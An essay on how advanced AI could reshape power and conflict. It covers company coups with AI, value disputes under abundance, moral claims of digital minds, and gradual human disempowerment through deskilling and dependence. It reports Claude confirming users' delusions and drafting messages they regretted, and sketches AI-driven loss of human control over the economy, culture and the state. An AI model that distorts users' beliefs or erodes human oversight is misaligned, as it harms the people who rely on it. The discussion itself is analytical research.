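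Voters might also protect property, or redistribute it. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that a government with many AIs of its own would be too strong for any company to overthrow, so normal democratic rules would still apply. Voters who now tolerate great fortunes for the sake of growth might feel differently about plutocrats who never die and no longer work, and could tax them until wealth gradually evened out. Democratic government seems the best protection against the danger from companies, but it does much less about the danger from the government itself. An AI force that no company could defeat would be just as hard for citizens to resist if a president refused to leave office. Parliament and the courts would need some control over that force before such a crisis began.

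Rivalry among the owners would help if none of them could defeat the rest. Competing companies would have to sell AI cheaply, which would pass much of the gain to customers, and each would have good reason to expose a rival's coup. But *The Intelligence Curse* warns that rivalry between states discourages sharing the gains, because a country that paid its people a basic income could fall behind one that invested the money.

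Sharing may slow an economy less than this suggests. Suppose two countries' economies would each grow by 20 per cent a year if they reinvested everything, and one country gives its people 1 per cent of what it would have invested. Its economy grows by 19.8 per cent a year instead, and after a century is still about 85 per cent as large as its rival's. That disadvantage is probably not fatal unless the first country to reach some new weapon can win everything. Then even a small delay could matter, and the country falling behind would have a reason to attack before it lost.

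Governments could try to avoid that race by agreement. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to sign a "Manchester Compact". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the agreement would cover human oversight, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. It would mean little without the United States. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that Donald Trump has dismissed international guardrails. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

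Burnham also said elected governments should shape AI's future, but keeping AI under human control would not by itself determine which humans controlled it. One person could still give the orders in a country that met all four conditions, with an AI that did exactly what it was told and inspectors who confirmed that it did.

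## Why conflict over values could grow when needs are met

If nobody seizes the machines and everyone has a secure share of their output, people will have little reason to fight over food or wages. But machines cannot make more of everything people fight about. They could build a good home for every Israeli and Palestinian, but they could not give both peoples sole sovereignty over Jerusalem. People and nations may also want things that only other people can give, such as respect for what they hold sacred or an old enemy's admission of wrong. And some decisions, such as whether to create a species to replace humanity, bind everyone, so people who disagree about them cannot all get their way.

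Values would therefore probably take up a larger part of politics. Suppose a town has ten disputes about money and two about religion, and abundance ends nine of the money disputes. Religion then accounts for two of the three that remain, though the town is no more divided over religion than before. The claim that abundance would make conflict over values worse, and not just more conspicuous, requires evidence that people quarrel about values more often or more bitterly when they have fewer other worries.

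### Fighting against peace

In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, but he was not sure people could bear to live under it forever. He relied on Plato's division of the soul into desire, reason and thymos, or spiritedness. Thymos makes people proud when others recognise their worth and angry when others do not. Abundance satisfies desire, and democracy recognises everyone as an equal, but neither satisfies what Fukuyama called megalothymia, the wish to be recognised as better than others.

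Francis Fukuyama thought that people with no injustice left to fight might fight out of boredom. If an earlier generation has already won the just cause, he wrote, "then they will struggle against the just cause". One of his examples was the students who protested in Paris in May 1968, most of whom came from comfortable families in one of the freest countries in the world. A graver example was August 1914, when cheering crowds filled the capitals of Europe after a century without a continent-wide war. He thought many in the crowds wanted war because civilian life was dull and lacked community.

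Both examples are weaker evidence than they seem. In 1968 millions of French workers also went on strike and won higher pay. According to Jeffrey Verhey's *The Spirit of 1914* (2000), German enthusiasm for the war came mostly from students and the urban middle class, while many workers and villagers were afraid. Hundreds of thousands of Germans had marched against war in the last days of July 1914. Still, the people who best fit Fukuyama's account in both years were well-off students, and under abundance nearly everyone might be that well off.

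Fukuyama thought the rich democracies of his time looked satisfied. Young American lawyers worried about keeping up their lifestyles, and many West Germans hesitated over reunification because of the cost. But he doubted that careers like those of the mountaineer Reinhold Messner or the property developer Donald Trump, who later went into politics, would be enough for the most ambitious people.

### From prices to principles

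Ronald Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, offers a less alarming theory and far more data. He assumes that people care most about whatever is scarce, and that their basic values form before adulthood and change little afterwards. A generation that grows up taking survival for granted should therefore care less about prices and order (what he calls materialist goals) and more about self-expression and having a say (post-materialist goals). The change should be slow, because it happens mainly as older people die.

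To test this, researchers asked people in six West European countries to choose the most important goals for their country from a list. In 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, but post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25. The young did not become more materialist as they aged over the next 35 years. By 2006, post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists in Western Europe as a whole. They led by 2 to 1 in the United States and 5 to 1 in Sweden, while in Pakistan materialists led by 55 to 1.

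Social class also came to matter less for how people voted. Inglehart notes that issues such as abortion and same-sex marriage divided American voters much more than class did in the presidential elections of 2000 and 2004.

Critics have mostly attacked the measurement. The short version of the questionnaire offered "fighting rising prices" as its only economic goal, so someone who feared for his job when prices were stable had no way to say so and could be classified as a post-materialist. *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change* (Clarke and colleagues, 1999) reports experiments in Canada and Germany that replaced this goal with a statement about unemployment. Many people moved from one category to the other, and the paper concludes that much of the shift since the early 1980s came from the wording. *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition* (Duch and Taylor,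 1993) found that education and current conditions explained people's answers better than the economy of their childhood. *Assessing the Validity of the Postmaterialism Index* (Davis and Davenport, 1999) questioned whether an individual's answers reflected any consistent outlook.

Inglehart and Abramson (1999) accepted that inflation affects the answers but argued that a trend remains after allowing for it. The trend has stopped where security stopped rising. West Europeans born after 1965 are no more post-materialist than those born just before them, and Inglehart attributes this to greater inequality, welfare cuts and youth unemployment. In *After Postmaterialism*, Inglehart (2016) objects that a critic had treated his theory as predicting the shift whatever the economic conditions. If he is right, abundance would change people's values only when they felt sure of keeping it. People who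 lived well on gifts that might stop could remain as materialist as earlier generations.

Economists have found a similar pattern among individuals. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, asked about 1,200 American voters to divide 100 points among ten issues according to how much each affected their vote. Voters in the lowest income group gave about 42 points to the five social issues, such as abortion and immigration, and those in the highest gave about 47. The difference is small, given that the highest group's income was more than fifteen times the lowest group's.

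Both surveys also made people choose between issues, so a voter who gave more points to abortion had to take them from something else. The results therefore show that values matter more relative to money, but they don't show that people feel more strongly about those values. On some questions people have become less hostile. In five West European countries, the share who said homosexuality was never justifiable fell from 44 per cent in 1981 to 21 per cent in 2006. Inglehart thinks security makes people more tolerant, so the prosperity that makes value disputes more prominent in politics may also make them less dangerous.

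### Do people want conflict?

People in rich countries now treat washing machines and internet access as necessities, and they will probably think the same about whatever AI invents. This gives some support to the belief, held by some people, that human beings want scarcity and would recreate it if machines removed it. It doesn't support their belief that the same is true of conflict, because people can want new luxuries without wanting enemies.

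Western Europe is the best test so far of whether people need war even when they are rich. Its countries fought each other for centuries, became rich after 1945, and have not fought each other since. Prosperity may not be the only reason, because they also had a common enemy, American protection and, in two cases, nuclear weapons. But if people needed war as they need food, that need should have shown within eighty years. Few people took up arms against rich democracies. The Red Army Faction in West Germany killed more than 30 people in almost three decades, and Fukuyama calls such groups a lunatic fringe that survived with help from the Soviet bloc.

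About 3,500 people died in Northern Ireland between the late 1960s and 1998 in a conflict mainly over whether it should belong to Britain or Ireland, even though both sides lived in a fairly rich country with a welfare state. Catholics also had material grievances about jobs and housing. Abundance might have removed those grievances, but it would not have settled the dispute over sovereignty.

The evidence suggests that people don't generally need conflict, but a few who want it could still do great harm. Fukuyama worried that modern weapons would make the next revolt against boredom far worse than the one in 1914.

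### Why money can make it worse

Rich societies often settle disputes by paying someone to give way. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) found that this can backfire. The researchers described imaginary peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Some participants held the disputed issue sacred, meaning they would not trade it for any benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46 per cent saw the land this way.

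A random third of each group heard a deal that required them to give way on such an issue. Another third heard the same deal with an added benefit, such as a billion dollars a year. The benefit reduced objections among participants who did not hold the issue sacred, but increased anger and support for violence among those who did. One version offered the settlers a life of peace and prosperity, roughly what AI companies promise everyone.

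The last third heard a deal in which the other side also gave up something sacred, or recognised a claim it had always denied. Among settlers who held the land sacred, this cut the odds of strongly supporting violence by three-quarters, although the concession had no material value. The deals were hypothetical, and real ones might affect people differently, but the harmful effect of payments has also appeared elsewhere. According to The University Record's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows*, Iranians who held their country's nuclear programme sacred more violently opposed giving it up when the deal included aid or relief from sanctions.

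So abundance would not let people settle their deepest quarrels with money. They could still apologize, which is no harder in a rich world than in a poor one.

### Building successors to humanity

Advanced AI would also give people new things to disagree about. In *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicts that the worst dispute of this century will be over whether to build machines with godlike intelligence, or "artilects". He calls those in favour Cosmists and those against Terrans.

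Cosmists point out that people live for about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, and that artilects could explore and understand it in ways people never will. They see humanity as a step towards something greater, and they could add that parents usually hope their children will surpass them. Terrans reply that artilects might come to regard people as pests. Even if this is unlikely, the Cosmists would be risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it.

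De Garis expects a war that kills billions. The Terrans, who oppose building artilects (machines far more intelligent than humans), would have to strike before the machines existed, and the Cosmists, who want to build them, would arm themselves in anticipation. This is the same commitment problem that makes a declining power attack early. But he gets his death toll by extrapolating from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which ignores the eighty years since. He also reports that his audiences split roughly evenly when they vote on whether to build artilects, and thinks this will make the conflict more bitter. Yet he says most of them, like him, were torn, and people who see merit in both sides are unlikely to kill for either.

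*Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) suggests that the two sides could avoid conflict if the Cosmists left Earth to the Terrans and built their machines in space. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, thought such an arrangement would be stable only for a time. The arrangement would give both sides most of what they want if the Terrans mainly want to keep living among humans. It would not reassure Terrans who fear an attack, because an artilect could come back. They would need good evidence that the machines would keep to the agreement.

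Safety might not end the dispute either. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with those who hope for a "worthy successor". Someone in the first group might accept distant machine civilisations if she saw them as merely empty of what she values, but not if she wanted those places for human beings.

### Whether AI systems have moral claims

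If an AI could suffer, its suffering would matter whatever it was made of. Companies can run millions of copies of a system, so ignoring its interests could be one of the worst things people have ever done. But a system that learned from human writing may talk about its feelings whether or not it has any, and giving AIs rights by mistake would hurt people too. If every copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win any election.

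In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and his colleague William MacAskill are hopeful about how digital minds will be treated. If treating them better requires little sacrifice, a minority who care could bargain with a majority who do not and greatly improve their treatment. This seems right for welfare. For example, a company could stop running a system in conditions that seemed to distress it, and most customers would never notice.

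It works much less well for the ownership of AIs. An abolitionist in 1850 would not have thought that better food for slaves gave her most of what she wanted. People who believe that owning a mind is slavery would probably react to an offer of money much as the settlers did. And if the AIs have moral claims, two groups of humans cannot settle the matter fairly between themselves.

### How far to change human nature

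De Garis also describes Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding machinery to their brains. Some of them think this would end the quarrel, since everybody could become a god. But he expects it to alarm the Terrans even more, because they would see their own children turn into something alien.

People who favour enhancement can argue that adults should control their own bodies, and that nobody can draw a clear line between curing and improving. A drug that prevents dementia at 80 might also sharpen memory at 30. Opponents worry about equality. In a later book, *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama argued that equal rights depend on a nature that all people share. If some people became as far above the rest as adults are above toddlers, they might stop treating the rest as equals.

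The obvious compromise is to let adults enhance themselves and let others refuse. Today, people who refuse might lose their jobs to enhanced rivals. Under abundance nobody would need a job, so the pressure to enhance would be weaker, though it would remain wherever people compete for partners, prestige or power. The compromise could still satisfy most people on both sides as long as enhancement did not let one group rule the other.

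That compromise isn't possible for children, because parents must decide before a child can. Whether a couple alter their daughter's genes or refuse to, she will live with their choice.

### Who decides the use of space

People disagree about what to do with space, even though its size makes it look easier to share. Some want to settle it soon, since other galaxies could support vast numbers of happy lives. Others would rather wait, because the first settlers might decide how it is used for every later generation. Still others would leave beautiful places as they are.

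Forethought's essay gives an example of how well a bargain could work. Most people might want a comfortable and recognisably human civilisation, and the Milky Way has ample room for that. A minority who want as much total wellbeing as possible could take all the other galaxies within reach. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted, even though one received far more space.

Two groups can also sometimes share the same place. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical struggle between deep ecologists, who value wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering. If they are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning a fight for total control, so fighting gets each side 50 per cent of what it wants on average. Suppose technology could keep a forest wild while sparing its animals most of their pain. If each side thought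 this 80 per cent as good as getting its own way, both should prefer it to fighting.

Bargains like these depend on the two sides wanting different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two people who worship different gods may have more in common with each other than with an environmentalist, yet find it harder to make a deal with each other, because each wants worship devoted only to their own god and no single act can satisfy both. If both wanted every galaxy for their own temples, they could do little better than divide the galaxies. Unlimited aims cause as much difficulty here as in the struggle over who controls the machines.

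Someone must also enforce the bargain. Moorhouse does not expect binding international treaties on space to hold, and he thinks expansion into space could come within decades once machines can manufacture what it requires. In their essay, he and MacAskill hope that superintelligence could make contracts nobody can break. If that proves impossible, whoever launches first may decide how space is used.

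### Nozick's many communities

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a more general answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them, so utopia should be a framework in which they can found, join and leave different kinds of communities. A central authority would protect the right to leave and stop communities from attacking each other. Within those limits, a community could be as strict as its members liked, and people would leave communities that served them badly.

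This fits Fukuyama's view that strong communities require some intolerance. He notes that the Puritans who settled New England wanted freedom to practise their own religion, not freedom of religion for everyone. Having many communities would also give people more ways to earn respect. A talented singer might get little notice in a town that admires athletes but be highly respected in one that admires music.

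Abundance would make it easier for people to change communities under Nozick's framework, because they could afford to move and wouldn't have to live near a particular factory or office. But it would also weaken communities' reasons to compete for members, which Nozick expected them to do because of what those members would contribute. If machines did all the work, a community might lose little when people left, and have little reason to treat them well or let newcomers in.

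The right to leave a community can also mean little in practice. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that former members of a Hutterite colony, a religious community that owns everything in common, had no claim to any of its property. The colony had expelled them after they joined another church. If a government paid each person's share of abundance to their community, leaving could be just as costly. Paying individuals directly would prevent the financial loss, but not the loss of family and friends.

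Children have not chosen their community. Nozick admitted that this was difficult, and thought somebody would have to make sure they knew about other ways of life. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas objected in part that nobody had asked most of the children for their views. An Amish teenager can still wonder about life outside the community, but parents who could edit a child's brain might remove her wish to leave before she ever felt it. The authority would then find that nobody left, even though everybody was allowed to.

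The framework cannot satisfy people whose values forbid what others do elsewhere. Nozick distinguished utopians who want to persuade everyone to live their way from those who would force everyone to, and the framework accommodates only the first group. But using force on outsiders is not always fanatical. Hardly anyone would tolerate a community that tortured its children, however far away it was. If another community ran thousands of digital minds and made them suffer for entertainment, some people would consider it a crime and others just a computer game. The authority could not stay neutral between them, because it would have to decide whether those minds also had the right to leave.

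## How people and institutions come to depend on AI they cannot follow

An authority that had to decide whether digital minds can suffer would probably ask an AI, and might have no way to check the answer. People can end up in that position by handing over one task after another, each time for a good reason, until they rely on machines they can't understand, correct or do without, like the people in *The Machine Stops*. This can happen without anyone seizing power or starting a war.

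### How delegation turns into dependence

Suppose Ruth runs the water supply of a small town. Every morning she decides which pumps to run and how much chlorine to add. She could become dependent on an AI in five steps:

1. The AI does the job better. It uses less power and notices leaks that Ruth would have missed.
2. Ruth delegates the job. At first she checks every schedule, then only the unusual ones.
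3. She loses practice. After five years she has not planned a single day, and her younger colleagues never have.
4. She can no longer judge the result. When the AI runs the pumps in a strange order, she can't tell whether it is being clever or has gone wrong.
5. Taking the job back becomes too costly. The town would have to train staff for years, and meanwhile they would run the water supply worse than the AI does.

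The early steps are good for almost everyone, because the town gets cleaner water for less money. Deskilling, which means losing an ability because a machine now does the task, is often harmless too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) does not count it as a loss of power when people who have satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars. A sailor who relies on satellites still knows whether he has reached the right harbour.

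Relying on AI becomes a problem when people can't judge its results. People who have lost practice at a task may still be able to judge the result, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Nobody could read the whole AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet specialists confirmed it by computer in a day. Ruth can send a sample to a laboratory to find out whether today's water is clean. But the sample won't show whether the AI is slowly wearing out the pumps, and no test can confirm that a town's budget is fair.

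A town may also let its skills lapse because keeping them looks like a waste of money. Suppose it costs $30,000 a year to keep Ruth's staff in practice, and the AI has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year. If the town can borrow engineers from its neighbours, a failure costs $1 million, or $20,000 a year on average, so the town saves money by not practising. Its neighbours make the same calculation. Once they have all stopped, there is nobody to borrow, and a failure might cost $3 million, or $60,000 a year. Every town would have been better off if they had all kept practising, but by then few people are left who could teach the others.

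### Doctors who work with AI

Medicine has some of the best evidence on these steps because doctors already use AI and researchers can count what they miss. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), reports that in one trial with 685 patients, this raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI raised the number of breast cancers found in screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading the scans by 44 per cent.

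Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had got used to AI performed without it. At four Polish centres, they compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

This is only a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't prove that AI makes doctors worse, though people often cite it as proof. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, and notes that studies like this can't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

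A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance.

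Chance alone does not easily explain the difference between the two results. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27 per cent. For the experienced Norwegians, the data make a fall of more than 24 per cent unlikely. But the Norwegian count left out the smallest growths, which accounted for much of the AI's benefit in the trial with 685 patients. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case using it would have done little to weaken their skills.

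Less experienced Norwegian doctors did benefit from the AI. They found polyps in 31.9 per cent of patients before it was introduced, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after it was removed. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first, so the doctors had neither learned from the AI nor lost skill. However, three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

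Beginners may even learn better with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with it did better in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes another study of colonoscopy with AI as a "reassuring signal". Together, these studies perhaps show that doctors can lose skill by using AI, but not that they generally do.

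A greater concern is whether doctors can tell when the AI is wrong. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors read scans much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or overlooked a cancer. Doctors trained in AI were still misled. Hospitals also used a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers tested it by comparing patients who developed sepsis with patients who did not. In any such pair, the model had only a 63 per cent chance of giving the patient with sepsis the higher risk score, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Staff had not noticed the problem in their daily work.

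In another trial, researchers gave doctors written descriptions of patients and scored their reasoning about the diagnosis. Doctors without access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 74 per cent, those with access scored 76 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent. Written cases are easier for AI to diagnose than real patients, who may be frightened and forget to mention a symptom. But if results like this held in hospitals, managers would have good reason to stop asking doctors to review the AI's diagnoses. Fewer doctors would then practise diagnosis, so fewer could catch the AI's rare mistakes.

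### Students who learn with AI

A doctor who uses AI has usually learned to work without it first, but a student may never learn to. Even so, AI can improve what students can do without it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own ways to use AI in class, and students then took exams without it, mostly with pen and paper. They scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than students in classes that did not get the AI, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. *StudentBench* (2026) tested tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, and found that students learned about as much from an AI tutor as from a human one.

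Both studies used AI set up for teaching, so they don't show what happens when students ask a chatbot for the answers. A student gets more practice from an AI that explains her mistake and sets another problem than from one that writes the answer. How much students learn may depend largely on how much of the work they still have to do themselves. This is a guess, but it would also explain why professional Go players got better after AI overtook them. They study with programs at home, but they have to play their own moves in a match.

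### Handing over beliefs and decisions

People also ask AI what to believe, whom to trust and what to write to a partner. Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how often this goes wrong by examining 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and co-author McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, so they were studying their own company's product.

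By one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a woman has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might falsely convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, or pressure her into caring less about nature. Or it might write a letter that argues for the side she opposes, which she sends without reading carefully.

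A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured its potential to disempower the user. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models rate that potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Only about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. But if people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot each day, the rate for beliefs comes to about 76,000 a day.

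The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some people went back to the AI for every message to a romantic interest, asking exactly what to say and when to send it.

In a few conversations, users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. About one in 2,000 conversations contained signs that someone had adopted a false belief, and some of these people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. About one in 5,500 contained signs that someone had acted in a way that did not fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say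 so.

However, the figures for rare cases are reliable only if the AI rates conversations very accurately. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but this measure counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. If the AI wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the cases it rated as severe distorted belief would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

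In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. This doesn't prove that Claude was making people more dependent, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or people may have become more willing to tell an AI about their troubles.

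The ratings also show why companies may fail to correct the problem. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them higher than the average conversation. They gave lower ratings than usual when they had acted against their values, since many of them regretted it, but higher ratings than usual when they had adopted a false belief. A company that trained its AI on user approval alone would therefore correct only the mistakes that users noticed.

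Because the study looked at each conversation separately, it can't show whether anyone gradually lost the ability to decide alone. People have always deferred to doctors, priests and parents. But an AI can answer at any hour and as often as someone asks, so people could rely on it for far more decisions than any human adviser would have time for.

### Why institutions have served people

Ruth's town would still try to provide its people with clean water, even if nobody there understood the pumps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole institutions could stop trying to meet such needs. They use the term for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. Douglas and co-author David Duvenaud also worked on the study of Claude's conversations.

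Kulveit and colleagues think these systems have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The researchers argue that the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that did not need people.

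Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee, which farmers, drivers and baristas supply because customers can pay. Most customers can pay because they too do useful work. If AI did the work, workers would lose their wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. Full automation of production would also weaken people's influence as consumers, unless they received income in another way.

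People might live better than ever on dividends or a basic income while deciding less and less. In the worst case, AIs would compete with people for land and energy until ordinary necessities became unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to "cattle in an industrial farm", which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence.

If people owned the AIs, the owners' wishes would still direct production. The argument then holds only if the owners also lose control, which could happen through the same steps as in Ruth's town. A firm might let an AI choose its suppliers, then its investments. If a person takes a week to check each decision and rival firms' AIs act within a second, the firm that checks will lose business to the ones that don't. The owners would still receive the profits, but may no longer understand how their firm makes them or what else it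 is doing.

People may lose skills even before AI can replace those skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect students and employers to stop investing in abilities they think AI will soon have. The young mathematicians who now doubt they will stay in research may be an early example. If many of them leave, universities will depend on AI sooner than its abilities alone would require.

### Culture without human hosts

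Ideas have also depended on people to spread them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, could grow only by converting outsiders or taking in children, and have dwindled to a few members. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence limits how much harm an idea can do, since beliefs that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear. The limit is loose, because ideologies have led to millions of deaths before they collapsed.

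A doctrine that destroys its believers can run out of people to spread it. AI could keep such a doctrine spreading by writing songs, stories and arguments for it, choosing who sees them, and discussing them with other AIs. AI could also test thousands of versions of a message to find the most persuasive one, leaving people less time to learn how to resist it. Many societies took years to recognise the dangers of spam and social media, which were much simpler.

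Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, is an early example of a pattern passing from one AI to another without anyone planning it. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later AIs. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating, so it is a poor example of a culture that no longer depends on people.

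Human culture might also thrive while losing its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them even though their artists now have better tools and can reach more people. People could likewise make wonderful music for one another while AIs produced most of what shaped public opinion.

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that culture is the most dangerous of the three systems because people might not notice the loss. Someone who can't find work knows something is wrong. But culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changed their culture, they might come to want different things and feel content.

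This is possible, but it makes the claim hard to test. If complaints are evidence that AI is taking over culture, and contentment is evidence that it has already done so, no public reaction could count against the claim. Researchers would need another test, such as telling people exactly how an AI had influenced their opinions and asking whether they still wanted to hold them. Sahoo proposes measuring how much of a country's popular culture people still make, choose and discuss with each other. This would measure how much AI had replaced people, but not whether they were worse off.

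### A state that lives on AI taxes

Politics is an example of how trouble in one system could spread to the others. A hypothetical democracy raises $100 billion a year, with $85 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending and $15 billion from taxes on company profits. Over twenty years, AI takes over most of the work. Revenue rises to $500 billion, but $490 billion now comes from AI companies and only $10 billion from people. The government pays everyone a generous basic income, and for a while nearly everyone is better off.

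The government's incentives have changed, though. A 10 per cent fall in people's earnings and spending used to cost it about 8.5 per cent of its revenue, and would now cost 0.2 per cent. If AI companies' profits fell by 3 per cent, the government would lose nearly $15 billion, more than people pay in tax altogether. Ministers would therefore consider the companies' requests carefully. Rentier states already face some of these incentives.

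This alone would not take power from voters, as the example of pensioners shows. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the other two systems then weaken the vote. The companies use some of their wealth to lobby politicians, as tobacco companies did for decades. They also run the AIs that write the news and advise people on how to vote. Many voters come to believe that taxing AI would reduce their own payments.

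Suppose one party promises to raise the tax anyway and wins the election. When the finance ministry asks its AI for a forecast, the AI predicts that the companies would leave. The ministry has not trained economists for fifteen years, so nobody there can tell whether the forecast is right. The minister drops the plan. People still vote and still get their payments, no AI has disobeyed an order, and nobody has broken the law.

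Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. The basic income solved an economic problem by making people depend on the state for money, when previously the state had depended on theirs. Using the state to protect culture could go wrong in the same way, because a government that decides what AIs may say to voters also gains power over them.

The ministry might find it very hard to recover. Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) describes institutions that lose so much expertise while dealing with one crisis after another that rebuilding it would take more than they are ever willing to commit. In his simulations, they reach this point within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to challenge the AI's decisions. These figures follow from the equations he chose and are not forecasts based on real governments.

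### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the forces that push society in one direction and leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom, so an AI that told them what to do might provoke a revolt instead of dependence.

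Jedlička adds that countries would not all follow the same path. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control of it. Early decisions can last a long time. Britain settled on a standard railway gauge in 1846, and switching to another after that would have been very expensive. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives, and that the upheaval could change or stop its development.

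Jedlička makes a good objection to the idea that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but his examples also fit the theory he criticises. The screenwriters could strike because the studios needed them, whereas the machine-breakers' revolts were mostly short-lived and the machines stayed. If AI can replace both strikers and police officers, later protesters will have less to bargain with than today's. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before any unrest. To refute Kulveit and colleagues, he would need to show that people can still resist once nobody needs their work, or that they are likely to win lasting protection before then.

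Workers can demand strong rights to income, information and a say in government while they still have jobs. If those rights become as hard to change as a railway gauge, they might last after the jobs have gone. But workers would have to make these demands while AI was still improving their lives, and many might see no reason to.

### Cowen and the missing conspiracy

Cowen makes a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, where he calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but is far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. A person is almost powerless if society unites against him, but societies hardly ever do so except against extreme criminals, and Cowen sees no reason to expect AIs to unite against people either. American and Chinese AIs seem unlikely to cooperate much, and people were already copying DeepSeek, a Chinese AI, for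 very little money. Cowen therefore expects many competing AIs, widespread human ownership, and lasting checks and balances.

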